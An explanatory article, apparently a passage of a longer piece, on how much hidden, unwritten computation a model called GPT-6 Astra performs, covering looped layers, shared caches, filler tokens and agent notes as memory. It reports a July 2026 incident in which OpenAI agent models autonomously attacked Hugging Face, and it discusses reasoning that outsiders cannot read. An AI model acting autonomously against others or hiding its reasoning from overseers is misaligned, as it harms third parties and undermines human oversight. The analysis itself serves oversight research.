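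A larger set of tests gives a less certain result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a person would need for a task that Astra has a 50% chance of solving without a chain of thought. With the original 31 short-answer benchmarks, the best estimate was 2.5 hours, but the margin of error was very large because Astra had almost perfect scores on ten of them. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. When they left out the benchmarks with almost perfect scores, it was 9.2 minutes.

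The researchers' overall guess for Astra is between eight minutes and an hour, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The two ranges overlap, since GPT-5.5's runs from under a minute to about an hour. The raw scores are firmer evidence of improvement. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average, although the researchers used a different prompt to stop Astra from reasoning in writing.

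Together, the tests make it likely that Astra can do considerably more unwritten computation than earlier OpenAI models. They do not show whether looping causes the difference, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with a version that lacks only the loops. Astra's training and data may also differ from those of earlier models, and Raschka thinks these explain most of its success. The tests also require little search, because each arithmetic sequence has one correct next step and each question can be answered by following a fixed series of facts.

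### When stored activations add depth

A limit on loops per token may not limit the depth of the whole computation. When a transformer writes a token, its attention layers read a cache of activations from earlier tokens. In a looped model, each loop normally keeps its own cache entries, which takes a lot of memory. Geiping and colleagues describe a scheme that uses less memory by having loops share a fixed number of slots.

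Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. The next token's first loop reads that slot and can continue from the result of the previous token's sixth loop. By its own sixth loop, the next token has a further result to pass on. Each token adds about five loops to a chain that doesn't go through any written word, so the words themselves could be meaningless filler. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could reach about 5,000 loops, even though the model runs only ten per token.

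Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. The person who ran the arithmetic test applied the point to Astra, noting that Pachocki didn't specify whether he measured depth for one token or a whole text. There is no direct evidence that Astra shares its cache this way, and a reader replied that OpenAI's statements would be close to dishonest if it did. Sharing can also hurt performance. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing a cache between the model's two passes and got a worse model, so they released the version with separate caches.

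Tests with filler tokens don't establish whether a model's computation gets deeper as the text grows. On competition mathematics, adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the question raised Astra's score by 12.4 percentage points. Growing depth could produce this gain, but an ordinary transformer could also produce it by using the extra positions as parallel workspace, with no additional depth.

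### Notes and tools as memory

An agent built on a language model also has state outside the network. A surrounding program runs the tools the model calls, adds their results to the transcript, and often lets the model keep notes. Even if each forward pass is shallow and retains nothing, the next one can read earlier output in the transcript and any notes.

A system like this can search without any single pass doing so. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program faster. In each round, the model proposes a change, a tool measures the running time, and the model records the result in its notes. After 200 rounds, the notes list 200 changes with their running times, and the model only has to pick the fastest. The system as a whole has searched through options and chosen one by a criterion, but a researcher who examined the network might find only an ability to suggest plausible changes. Limiting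 the network's depth or removing its recurrence would not stop this search. The criterion would at least be in plain text, so the developers could read and change it.

How a system stores its state can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations. The setups differ in more than one way, so memory may not account for the whole gap. ARC Prize calls the preserved state opaque, which may mean only that outsiders cannot read it.

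The same difficulty arises when agents do something that nobody wanted. Kahn reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models working as agents autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an incident is evidence of goal-directed behaviour by a whole system over many passes, but it doesn't show whether the goal came from the instructions, from something an agent had written earlier, or from a preference in the weights.

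Outsiders could test some of this without access to the weights, because they control much of what an agent reads. They could let an agent work on a harmless task until it settled on an approach, then delete its notes or replace them with notes that serve another aim. If the agent took up the new aim, it would have been getting its direction mainly from the text. If it kept returning to the old aim under instructions that favoured neither, the weights would be the more likely source.
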